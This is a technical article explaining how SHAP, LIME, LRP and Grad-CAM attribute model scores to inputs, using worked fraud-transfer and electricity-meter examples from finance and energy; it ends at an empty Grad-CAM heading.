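# SHAP, LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM as justifications for flagged decisions in finance and energy

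## Flagged decisions and the records kept of them

Banks and energy companies use machine-learning models to search very large numbers of cases for the few that need attention, such as loans that may default, payments that may be fraudulent, meters that may be recording too little, and transformers that may be about to fail. Such a model is a program with rules fitted to past cases. It computes a score from the data on each new case, and if the score passes a limit set by the company, the case is flagged for action or human review.

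Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read, so companies run a second calculation alongside the score. This produces an attribution, which assigns each input a number or colour to represent how much it contributed to that one output. SHAP, LIME, LRP and Grad-CAM are common ways of calculating attributions. Companies often present the attribution as the reason for the flag, but whether it should count as one depends partly on who is asking and what they have to do next.

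### A bank transfer

Suppose a retired customer instructs her bank, late on a Sunday evening, to send £6,200 to an account she has never paid before. The bank has most of what its model needs: the amount, the hour, her earlier payments, her phone and its apparent location, and whatever the bank knows about the receiving account. Some of these inputs are required by *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, the technical standards of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). To skip the usual extra identity check on a low-risk online payment, a firm must look for malware in the session, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location of the payer and a high-risk location of the payee. It must also combine its risk factors, including the customer's past spending, into one risk score for that payment.

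Fraud is rare, which makes scoring hard. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) uses 201,295 simulated payments over 21 days, and 1,792 of them (0.89 percent) are fraudulent. The experiment uses XGBoost, a common type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model takes 15 inputs and returns a score between 0 and 1.

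The bank still has to choose its thresholds. Banks have good reason to keep theirs private, but one online retailer's are public. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large merchant whose model scored every card purchase from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approved purchases scoring below 500, which made up 82.1 percent of the total, and set its threshold for automatic rejection at 617, which caught another 3.2 percent. Fraud analysts reviewed the purchases in between, plus some outside that range that the merchant's own rules of thumb had selected. A bank would set different thresholds for transfers, but it could use the same arrangement. If the Sunday transfer scored 580 on this merchant's scale, an analyst would review it.

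At the merchant, the analyst saw the score and the order details: addresses, items, browser and device type, internet connection location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst could let the purchase through, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who would investigate further or contact the customer. Escalated cases were much more likely to be decided correctly, but they took far more time, and the merchant judged its analysts on speed. Only about 15 percent of the purchases in the study's review set were fraudulent, so an analyst who treated every flag as a finding of fraud would have been wrong about five times in six. The pressure on banks may grow, because the agreed text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation strengthens the duty to monitor transactions and covers real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts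 published*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

Suppose the analyst phones the customer, hears that the money is for a builder, and releases the payment. The bank then has a file with the payment data, the score, the flag, the analyst's decision and perhaps a note of the call. That file becomes important if the builder turns out not to exist. Gilfix and Gicqueau, two American lawyers, argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that stored alerts and review decisions may shape later claims over what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. A good audit trail, the stored record from which a later examiner can reconstruct a decision and its grounds, can therefore serve as evidence for the bank or against it.

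### An electricity meter

Some of the energy that enters a grid is lost as heat in the wires. Customers use the rest of the missing energy without being billed for it, and engineers call this part non-technical losses. Theft is the main cause, but *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection using Artificial Intelligence* (2016) also lists broken meters and mistakes in reading, data processing and billing. A flag on a meter therefore indicates missing energy, which may have a cause other than theft.

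Coma-Puig and Carmona (2020), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection*, describe a working system that their university in Barcelona built for a Spanish multinational utility company. For example, a flat might normally use about 290 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, close to the typical 3,500 a year among the customers they studied, and then drop to 90 and stay there. The model's inputs include the drop itself, the ratio of the flat's consumption to that of similar customers, and the shape of its consumption over time. They also include the history of technicians' visits, the months since the company last cut the power for non-payment, and the number of past losses the company has found in the same building, street and zone.

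The later version of this system scores each customer by the kWh that the company could expect to recover by sending someone to visit. For each campaign, the company chooses a region, a tariff and a type of supply, the system ranks the customers, and those at the top go into a report. The threshold is a position in this ranking and need not be a fixed score, so the same customer could be flagged in one campaign and not in another, depending on who else is on the list. In the original design, company staff then read the report and decided whom to visit.

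The company records one of three results for each technician's visit. It records *Fraud* when it detects a non-technical loss (although such losses can have other causes), *Correct* when the technician checks the installation and finds nothing, and *Impossible* when the visit is inconclusive, usually because the technician could not reach the meter. For customers with cancelled contracts, many campaigns reached a precision of around 50 percent, so about half of the visits in a good campaign found no loss.

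The record of the visit then goes back into the system, first as a labelled example from which the next model learns, and in later months as an input to that customer's own score. A careless entry can therefore affect a household for years. It can also distort the model for everyone, because the labels over-represent the kinds of customer the company has visited most, such as repeat offenders. An auditor who wants to know why the flat came top of the list in March needs the profile, the ranking and the model as they stood then, as well as the visit record.

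### What the reviewer, the customer and the auditor need

Two payments can score 580 for different reasons. A call to the customer may settle the matter if the score reflects an unfamiliar payee, but calling her phone is unwise if the score reflects malware on it. An analyst who has only the score must work out from the raw data where to begin.

A high score can also rest on an absurd pattern. When Coma-Puig and Carmona plotted SHAP attributions for their first model, they found that one input, the months since a routine visit had last ended as *Impossible*, raised the predicted recovery by as much as 25,000 kWh in one case. The input's next largest effect was about a tenth of that. A failed visit, such as one to a locked meter cupboard, does not justify such a figure. The effect came from a single past case in which the company had recovered 260,000 kWh, about five times the next largest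 recovery, and which the model had linked to the customer's visit history. After they cut that case's label to about a quarter of its value and retrained the model, the outlying attributions disappeared. Nobody could have found the fault from the scores alone. The example shows that attributions can help people who build models, but not that they give a sound reason for flagging a particular household.

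The reviewer needs something short that bears on the next action. It also helps if it uses the reviewer's terms, which are seldom the model's. A plain attribution names columns of a table, and the analyst has to get from "hour of day, +130" to "this looks like somebody emptying an account overnight" on her own. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes a fraud-prevention system for which researchers and experienced analysts drew up a list of suspicious patterns. Three in-house experts then reviewed 1,561 transactions and marked the patterns they saw in each.

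Customers mostly want to know what happened and what they can do about it. In *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, Wilson (2025) writes that loan applicants need clear feedback on the decision and on which factors they could improve. A lender can meet this need with a reason code, a short standard statement such as "debts too high for income", or with a counterfactual, a statement of what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Neither transfers easily to fraud, because telling every blocked payer "this would have gone through at £5,400" would teach thieves how to avoid being blocked. The household with the flagged meter has a different complaint. If the count of past losses in its building moved it up the list, no change in its own behaviour would have helped, and it may reasonably ask whether that count is grounds for a visit at all.

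An auditor reviews many cases after the fact and has no flag to clear. According to Wilson, internal auditors' needs include easily documented decisions, checks for unfair bias, validation of flagged transactions, and comparison of the model's decisions with human judgement. A one-sentence explanation of a single customer's case is of limited use for this work. The auditor has to establish that the explanation on file is the one the reviewer saw, that the same calculation would reproduce it, and that similar cases were treated similarly. This takes more detail than a customer's letter contains, and more than an analyst could use when clearing a flag.

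### Terms

An attribution is one kind of *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate procedure calculates after the model has been trained. The alternative is an *interpretable model*, whose structure a person can read, such as a scorecard that adds points for each answer, a short decision tree, or an additive model, in which each input makes a separate contribution to the total. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or branching points, so a tree with four hundred branches is not readable in practice. The vocabulary is not settled. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it got there, and they note that NIST, the American standards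 agency, uses the two words the other way round.

An explanation can be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering a whole model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think local explanations mainly concern customers, and global ones developers, validators and regulators. The division is not strict, since Coma-Puig and Carmona found the fault in their model by comparing many local attributions.

Every SHAP-type attribution is measured from a *baseline*, a reference case or set of reference data. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, describe the usual choice, the model's average prediction over a background dataset. Suppose the average score over a bank's reference payments is 120. The Sunday transfer scored 580, leaving 460 points to explain, and SHAP might assign 210 to the new payee, 150 to the amount, 130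 to the late hour and −30 to the familiar phone. If the bank keeps the same model but uses only late transfers to new payees as its reference, with an average score of 520, the same payment has only 60 points to explain. The new payee and the late hour will probably lose most of their share, because every reference payment now has them too.

Three further terms describe how good an explanation is. *Faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model does. *Plausibility* is how right it looks to a person. The two can easily differ. An inspector would accept "consumption fell sharply" and doubt "a technician once found the door locked", yet for the case with the outlying attribution, the odd-looking reason matched what the model did more closely. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the run, the input or the model changes slightly. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger point out that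 Kernel SHAP, a widely used shortcut for estimating SHAP values, can return different attributions for the same input on different runs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithful, unstable, and plausible but misleading explanations among the limits of current techniques.

### The four methods

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides the difference between a model's output and the baseline among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the case, fits a simple model to the results, and uses the simple model's weights as the attribution. LRP (Layer-wise Relevance Propagation) distributes a neural network's output backwards, layer by layer, to every point of the input. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) marks the regions of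 an image that contributed most to an answer, using the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to its internal feature maps.

SHAP and LIME suit tables, and both the transfer and the meter profile are rows in a table. SHAP is well known in finance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the methods British firms used most were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs for the model as a whole. LRP and Grad-CAM suit neural networks that work on images and signals, such as a drone photograph of a cracked insulator or the vibration trace of a turbine. They usually produce a *heatmap*, an attribution drawn over the picture or signal with stronger colour where the contribution is larger. This division is not strict. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, for example, apply SHAP to electricity readings over time by treating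 each time point as a separate input.

People who build, use and regulate these systems hold three views of attributions. Some accept an attribution as an adequate reason for a flag. Others consider it a poor substitute for an interpretable model, which they think the company should have used from the start. A third group treats it as evidence that the company must test before a reviewer relies on it. They disagree about whether an attribution describes what the model did and whether another method, baseline or run would have given different reasons. They also disagree about whether attributions help reviewers and whether attributions meet the legal duties to explain decisions and keep records.

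## How SHAP and LIME divide a score among its inputs

SHAP and LIME both rerun the model on altered versions of the case and compare the scores. Neither needs access to the model's internals, although a fast version of SHAP for tree models uses them to save time. A made-up fraud model shows where the numbers come from, with only two inputs so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

Let A be 1 if the payee is new to the customer and 0 if not. Let B be 1 if the amount is unusually large for that customer and 0 if not. The model is

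score = 10 + 30A + 20B + 40AB

and the bank flags any payment that reaches 60.

| Payment | A | B | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee, usual amount | 0 | 0 | 10 | no |
| New payee, usual amount | 1 | 0 | 40 | no |
| Known payee, large amount | 0 | 1 | 30 | no |
| New payee, large amount | 1 | 1 | 100 | yes |

The transfer to be explained is the one in the last row. The new payee alone adds 30 points to its score, and the large amount alone adds 20. The term 40AB adds another 40 points only when both inputs are present, so it is not obvious how to divide those points between them. Most of the mathematics below is about that division.

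### The Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which takes its rule for dividing a score from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work in game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is a weighted average of the profit she adds when she joins each possible group of colleagues. In SHAP, the inputs are the employees and the score is the profit.

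The calculation for the transfer starts from a baseline payment with the payee input (A) and the amount input (B) both set to 0, which scores 10, and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. Switching the payee first raises the score from 10 to 40, and switching the amount then raises it to 100, so the payee adds 30 and the amount adds 60. In the other order, the amount adds 20 and the payee adds 70. Averaging the two orders gives 50 for the payee and 40 for the amount. These add up to 90, which is the transfer's score of 100 minus the baseline's 10.

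The general formula for input i is

φ(i) = sum over every group S without i of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, both shares are one half, so a plain average was enough.

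Shapley's rule follows from four conditions, or axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out along with the proof:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference between the score and the baseline score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every group receive the same amount.
- Dummy: an input that makes no difference to any group receives nothing.
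- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two simpler scores, each input's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

The fraud score shows why these conditions leave only one answer. Its 90 points split into three smaller scores, 30A, 20B and 40AB. In 30A, the amount makes no difference, so by the dummy condition it gets nothing, and by efficiency the payee gets all 30 points. In the same way, the amount gets all 20 points of 20B. In 40AB, the two inputs are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get 20 points each. By additivity, the payee must then get 30 + 20 = 50 points and the amount 20 + 20 = 40. The general proof works the same way for any number of inputs, because every such score is a sum of pieces like these.

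Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different conditions. Their *local accuracy* is the efficiency condition, and their *missingness* requires that an input absent from the case receive nothing. *Consistency* requires that if the bank changes its model so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every group, that input's attribution must not fall. Consistency matters when comparing explanations before and after a model update.

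The proof is sound, but it takes v as given, and someone has to choose which output v measures. If v measures the flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not), the payee and the amount get one half each, because neither triggers the flag alone. Someone also has to choose what the model receives in place of an input treated as absent, and this second choice causes more trouble.

### What it means to remove an input

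Most models cannot score a payment with arbitrary columns left blank, so a program that removes an input must substitute a value. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) distinguishes using one fixed value from using many values drawn from data. A fixed value is simple, and the worked example used one, but it can be unrealistic. Chen and colleagues point out that the average of a yes-or-no input is a fraction between 0 and 1, which no real case has. They recommend drawing replacements from a set of reference cases and averaging the scores.

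Suppose the bank keeps 100 past payments for this purpose. Seventy have neither feature, ten have only a new payee, ten have only a large amount, and ten have both. The average score across all 100 is 24, so there are now 76 points to divide. To find the score when only the new payee is known, the program has to fill in the amount, which it can do in two ways.

*Independent* removal draws the amount from all 100 payments. Twenty of them are large, so the expected score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52. *Conditional* removal draws the amount only from payments that also went to a new payee. Half of those are large, so the expected score is 70. The full calculation gives the payee 42 and the amount 34 under independent removal, and 40.5 and 35.5 under conditional removal.

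The gap is small in this case, but it can be large when inputs overlap heavily. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that uses one input and ignores a second, related input. Suppose such a model scores a payment 100 if the payee is new and 0 if the payee is known, and half of the reference payments go to new payees. The data also has a "late at night" column, which matches the payee column in nine payments out of ten but has no effect on the score. For a late payment to a new payee, independent removal assigns 50 to the payee and 0 to the late hour. Conditional removal assigns 30 to the payee and 20 to the late hour, because the expected score is 90 among late payments, compared with 50 among all payments.

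*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* treats the spread of credit among related inputs as a fault of conditional removal. Chen and colleagues note that it may help to detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through other columns. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice in its title depends on the use. That seems right, and the uses are fairly easy to separate for flags. If the hour had no effect on the score, a note on file that gives it 20 points is a bad account of why the model flagged the payment. But a lender checking whether postcode stands in for ethnicity may want that kind of number.

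Independent removal, however, can create impossible cases. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) give their fraud models both the time since an account's last transaction and its number of transactions in the previous 24 hours. Independent removal could combine a last transaction three days ago with five transactions in the past day. No account can have both values, but the model still scores the combination, and that score goes into the average.

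Conditional removal avoids such cases but is much harder to carry out. Hardly any reference payments will match a given payment on amount, hour, device and location, so there are few or no rows to average. Chen and colleagues think the most promising solution is to train a second model to estimate the missing values or the expected scores. The attribution then depends on how good that model is, which is difficult to check.

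Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and then assumed independence to make the calculation practical, so the name covers both kinds of removal. The axioms do not determine which kind to use, since both satisfy them. Chen and colleagues explain that the axioms apply to the expected scores v(S), not directly to the model. In the example above, the late hour changes an expected score, so the dummy condition does not force its attribution to zero.

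### The cost of an exact answer

Two inputs make four combinations, and every further input doubles the number. The XGBoost model of simulated payments described earlier has 15 inputs, which make 32,768 combinations. If the bank averages over 100 reference payments, explaining one payment takes about 3.3 million runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 inputs, and the card-payment data that Uddin and Aziz use has 433 columns.

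Programs usually estimate the shares by drawing a few hundred random orders, switching the inputs on in each order as in the worked example, and averaging the changes for each input. The estimate is right on average, and drawing four times as many orders roughly halves its typical error. However few orders the program draws, the shares add up to the difference between the actual score and the baseline, because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the actual score. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the program has drawn enough orders for the individual shares to be stable.

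This can be slow. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, used a large neural network to forecast a week of hourly electricity demand for TransnetBW, a German transmission company. Sampling only ten orders took 484 seconds per explanation. They then grouped the inputs, with one group for each of the past seven days of demand and one for each other variable, such as temperature, which cut the time to 3.5 seconds. Finally, they trained a new network to make forecasts with whole groups left out, so that the program needed no replacement values, and obtained exact SHAP values for all groups in 0.6 seconds. However, training took longer, the forecast error was about 1 percent higher, and the explanation could not show the effect of a particular hour of past demand.

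### The shortcut for tree models

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced a calculation that needs much less computation for models made of decision trees, including XGBoost and many of the other models companies use on tables of data. A decision tree sends a case left or right at each split until it reaches a leaf, which holds the number that the tree adds to the score.

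The TreeSHAP algorithm can remove an input without substituting another value for it. At a split on an input that is present, the calculation follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on a removed input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every combination of inputs would still be slow, because the running time grows as T × L × M × 2^M for T trees, L leaves per tree and M inputs.

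TreeSHAP goes through each tree once instead. It tracks what proportion of all the combinations would reach each leaf, grouped by size because the Shapley weights depend on size. Inputs that are not on the path to a leaf do not affect whether a case reaches it, so the calculation can ignore them. Because Shapley values are additive, the program can then sum the results over the trees. The amount of computation falls to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For a model with 15 inputs and trees of depth 6, this is a reduction by a factor of roughly 13,000.

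TreeSHAP's speed made some analyses possible for the first time in 2019. For medical records with 333 inputs, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to give stable results. TreeSHAP also uses no random draws, so it always gives the same numbers for the same model and case. Uddin and Aziz use it for their XGBoost model. For their graph neural network, which links payments that share a card or a merchant, they have to use Kernel SHAP, a sampling method, and they apply it only to the final layers. Those layers take in numbers computed by earlier layers, so the attributions do not refer directly to a payment's amount or hour.

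"Exact" needs some care here. The algorithm computes exact Shapley values for its own way of removing inputs, which, as Chen and colleagues say, only approximates conditional removal. The two-input fraud score shows how far off it can be. A single tree can represent that score with its first split on the payee or with its first split on the amount, and all four payments get the same scores either way. With the same 100 reference payments as before, the attributions are:

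| How the calculation removes an input | New payee | Large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 42 | 34 |
| Conditionally | 40.5 | 35.5 |
| Along the tree, payee split first | 51 | 25 |
| Along the tree, amount split first | 31.5 | 44.5 |

Each row adds up to 76, but the top reason differs between the last two rows, even though their models behave identically. A real model adds up many trees with different first splits, so some of this difference will probably cancel out. Lundberg and colleagues also provide a version that removes inputs independently by comparing the case with each reference case in turn (they used 200). It is slower when the reference set is large, but for this score it would give 42 and 34 whichever way the tree was built. An auditor cannot tell which version produced the numbers if the file lists the method only as "TreeSHAP".

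### LIME

LIME is a year older than SHAP, and no theory of fair shares lies behind it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply close to one case. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are either present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of an image.
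2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, with the number of parts also chosen at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original case. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose a small number K of parts and fit a linear model to the scores, using only those parts. The fitted coefficients are the attribution.

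For the last step they use Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, to choose the K parts. They then fit the coefficients by ordinary weighted least squares. Written as one objective, the explanation is the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

In this expression, f is the original model and π is the closeness weight. L measures unfaithfulness, and for a linear g it is the sum over all copies of π × (score from f − score from g)². Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K parts and to infinity otherwise, which makes K a hard limit. They argued that a limit was needed because nobody can take in hundreds of weighted reasons.

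LIME's main weakness, which its developers acknowledged, is that no linear model will imitate the original model well if the original bends sharply even within the neighbourhood. L measures how poor the fit is, so a bank could report it with the explanation or withhold explanations that fit poorly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process introduces its own uncertainty. LIME's developers explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies.

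LIME can also be fitted to the fraud score. With two inputs there are only four possible copies, so sampling is unnecessary, and K can be 2. The linear model, c + aA + bB, has three adjustable numbers and four scores to match (100, 40, 30 and 10). It cannot match them all, and the weights on the copies determine the size of the error at each score.

With equal weights, the best fit is 0 + 50A + 40B. The attributions are the same as SHAP's, though the fitted score for the transfer is 90 instead of 100. Suppose the weights instead favour copies close to the transfer, with 1 for the transfer itself, 0.5 for each copy with one input removed, and 0.1 for the copy with both removed. The attributions become 62 and 52. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, the copy with both inputs removed hardly counts and the attributions approach 70 and 60.

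Those last figures are the falls in score when one input is removed from the transfer. Removing the new payee lowers the score from 100 to 30, a fall of 70, and removing the large amount lowers it to 40, a fall of 60. Each figure includes the whole 40-point interaction, so they add up to 130, more than the 90-point difference between the transfer and the baseline. LIME does not require its attributions to add up to any particular total, so an analyst who treats them as shares of the score will misread them.

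Using LIME on a real payment is more complicated than this. The standard LIME software for tables turns numeric inputs into ranges by default, so the amount £6,200 might become "amount over £1,900", and LIME assigns the attribution to that range. It also draws the altered copies at random from values like those in the training data. Whoever runs the software chooses the width of the ranges, the number of copies and the width of the neighbourhood, or leaves them at their defaults.

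### Kernel SHAP is LIME with different weights

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression and Shapley's formula can be made to agree. LIME's authors had picked their weights and penalty by judgement, and with those choices the regression does not generally produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee worked out which choices do. There must be no complexity penalty, and a copy that keeps k of the M inputs must have the weight

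(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with this weight.

For the fraud score, M is 2. A copy that keeps one input has the weight 1 / (2 × 1 × 1), or one half. For the copies that keep both inputs or neither, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the fitted model must match those two scores exactly. So c must be 10, and a + b must be 90. Within that limit, the regression brings the fitted scores for the other two copies as close as it can to 40 and 30. Matching those scores exactly would require a = 30 and b = 20, which add up to 50, or 40 points too few. Because the two copies have equal weight, the squared error is smallest when 20 points are added to each, which gives a = 50 and b = 40 again.

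| Weights: nothing removed, B removed, A removed, both removed | New payee | Large amount | Fitted score, transfer | Fitted score, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 62 | 52 | 97.3 | −16.7 |
| Very narrow neighbourhood | 70 | 60 | 100 | −30 |
| Kernel SHAP: infinite, 0.5, 0.5, infinite | 50 | 40 | 100 | 10 |

The first and last rows match only because there are two inputs. If there are three inputs and a score of 60 appears only when all are present, Shapley's rule gives each input 20, while a regression with equal weights gives each 15 and leaves 15 points unassigned.

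LIME steadily reduces a copy's weight as it gets further from the case, whereas Kernel SHAP gives high weights to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the inputs and very low weights to those in between. With 15 inputs, a copy that keeps one input gets 1,716 times the weight of a copy that keeps seven. This is reasonable given Kernel SHAP's aim, since an input's effect is easiest to see when it is the only one present or the only one absent.

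Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values if its regression covers every combination of inputs. Usually it covers only a sample, so the result is an estimate. Chen and colleagues tested a version that pairs each sampled combination with its opposite, which contains only the inputs the first leaves out. For a given amount of computing, this version came closest to the true values on datasets with 10 and 79 inputs. On a dataset with 280 inputs, methods that spend more of their samples on the most variable inputs did better. Models with few inputs don't need sampling. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) applies both Kernel SHAP and LIME to a neural network that detects power-system faults from six inputs. Six inputs make only 64 combinations, so a program could calculate them all.

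Lundberg and Lee offered some evidence that people prefer Shapley's way of dividing a score. They described a sickness score to 30 people and asked how much of a score of 2 was due to each symptom. The score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives each symptom 1, than with LIME. A very narrow LIME fit gives each symptom −3, because removing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5. But people who are asked to divide a total will naturally give answers that add up to it. The experiment does not show that SHAP's shares are better for a reviewer who wants to know what would change the score.

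### What the numbers state

For the transfer, "new payee: 50" means that switching the payee from known to new accounts for 50 of the 90 points between this payment and this particular baseline, averaged over the possible orders. If the payee were known, the score would fall by 70 points, not 50.

An input's share of the score also does not measure its causal effect in the world. Chen and colleagues describe independent removal as an intervention on the values that go into the model, not on the things those values represent. Sarpong and Commey write that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that people rarely state these assumptions, which seldom hold. If the customer had paid her builder £20 a month earlier, he would no longer be a new payee, and the same large transfer would score 30 and go through without a flag, although he would be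 no more honest.

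## How LRP and Grad-CAM trace a network's output to parts of an image or signal

SHAP and LIME run the model many times, which can be slow for images, since a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 inputs. LRP and Grad-CAM avoid these repeated runs by using the numbers inside a neural network, so a company can apply them only to networks whose internals it can read.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. In the most common design, it outputs the total if the total is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's *activation*, and it feeds the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each class, such as "cracked" or "normal". The *gradient* of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score would change if that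 activation rose slightly.

### LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The calculation starts at the output and gives the output neuron the whole score as its *relevance*. It then divides that relevance among the neurons in the layer below, divides each of their shares among the neurons below them, and continues until it reaches the pixels. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each and adds them up. The total must stay the same at every layer:

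score = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

This resembles the efficiency condition for Shapley values, but SHAP divides the difference between a score and a baseline, whereas LRP divides the whole score. Bach and colleagues assume that a score of zero marks the boundary between "present" and "absent", so they first subtract 0.5 from the output of models that produce probabilities. LRP doesn't require reference cases, but someone must choose the rule for dividing each neuron's relevance.

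Let z(i) be input i's activation times its weight, let z be the neuron's total, and let R be the neuron's relevance. Three common rules are:

- Basic rule: input i receives R × z(i) / z.
- Epsilon rule: the same, but with a fixed number ε added to z if z is positive or zero, and subtracted if it is negative.
- Positive-only rule: the calculation ignores the negative contributions and divides R among the positive ones in proportion to their size.

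For example, a neuron with no bias and a relevance of 1 might have input activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1 and −1. The contributions are then 2 and −1, so their sum, z, is 1.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second input lowered the neuron's output. The basic rule assigns it a relevance of −1, the epsilon rule assigns it −0.5, and the positive-only rule assigns it 0.

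The basic rule can produce very large relevances when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight were −1.9, z would be 0.1, and the rule would turn a relevance of 1 into 20 and −19. Setting ε to 1 reduces these to about 1.8 and −1.7, but some relevance is then lost at each step, and a very large ε absorbs almost all of it. A bias also absorbs relevance. With a bias of 1, the original neuron would output 2, and if its relevance were also 2, the basic rule would pass on 2 and −1 and leave the remaining 1 with the bias.

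The positive-only rule loses no relevance to ε. It is the case α = 1, β = 0 of a more general rule that divides α × R among the positive contributions and β × R among the negative ones, where α + β = 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the two inputs get 2 and −1, as under the basic rule. Bach and colleagues illustrate the formula with α and β both set to 0.5. Each input then gets 0.5, so the input that lowered the output appears to support it.

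These differences carry through to the final map. Suppose a second neuron receives the same two inputs with weights of 0.5 and 2, so that it outputs 3, and the score is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, 4. The first neuron then has a relevance of 1, as before, and the second has 3, which it passes down as 1 and 2. Under the basic rule, the first input gets 2 + 1 = 3 and the second gets −1 + 2 = 1. Under the positive-only rule, each gets 2. SHAP, with both inputs set to zero as the baseline, gives 2.5 and 1.5. All three results add up to 4 for the same network and case, but the first input matters three times as much as the second under the basic rule and equally under the positive-only rule.

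Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy, and they showed that conservation alone permits poor answers. For example, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give the correct total, but every pixel would appear to support the decision. People also mix rules within one network. For tissue images, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final layer and the α and β rule in the convolutional layers. Reproducing an LRP map therefore requires the rule and its settings for every layer.

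Hertel and colleagues give a related reason for preferring SHAP in load forecasting. They write that LIME, Grad-CAM and LRP either highlight important inputs without showing how they affect the forecast, or fail the efficiency condition. Whether this criticism applies to LRP depends on the rule used. The basic rule shows the direction of an input's effect and preserves total relevance if the network has no bias terms, but the epsilon rule does not preserve the total.

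LRP heatmaps often use red for pixels that support the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Bach and colleagues divide every pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the same image, so the strongest pixel always gets full colour. The heatmap for a solar cell that barely passed the threshold could then look as alarming as the heatmap for a shattered one. They found that scaling over a whole set of images can better show how the model decides, because it preserves differences in strength between images.

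### Grad-CAM

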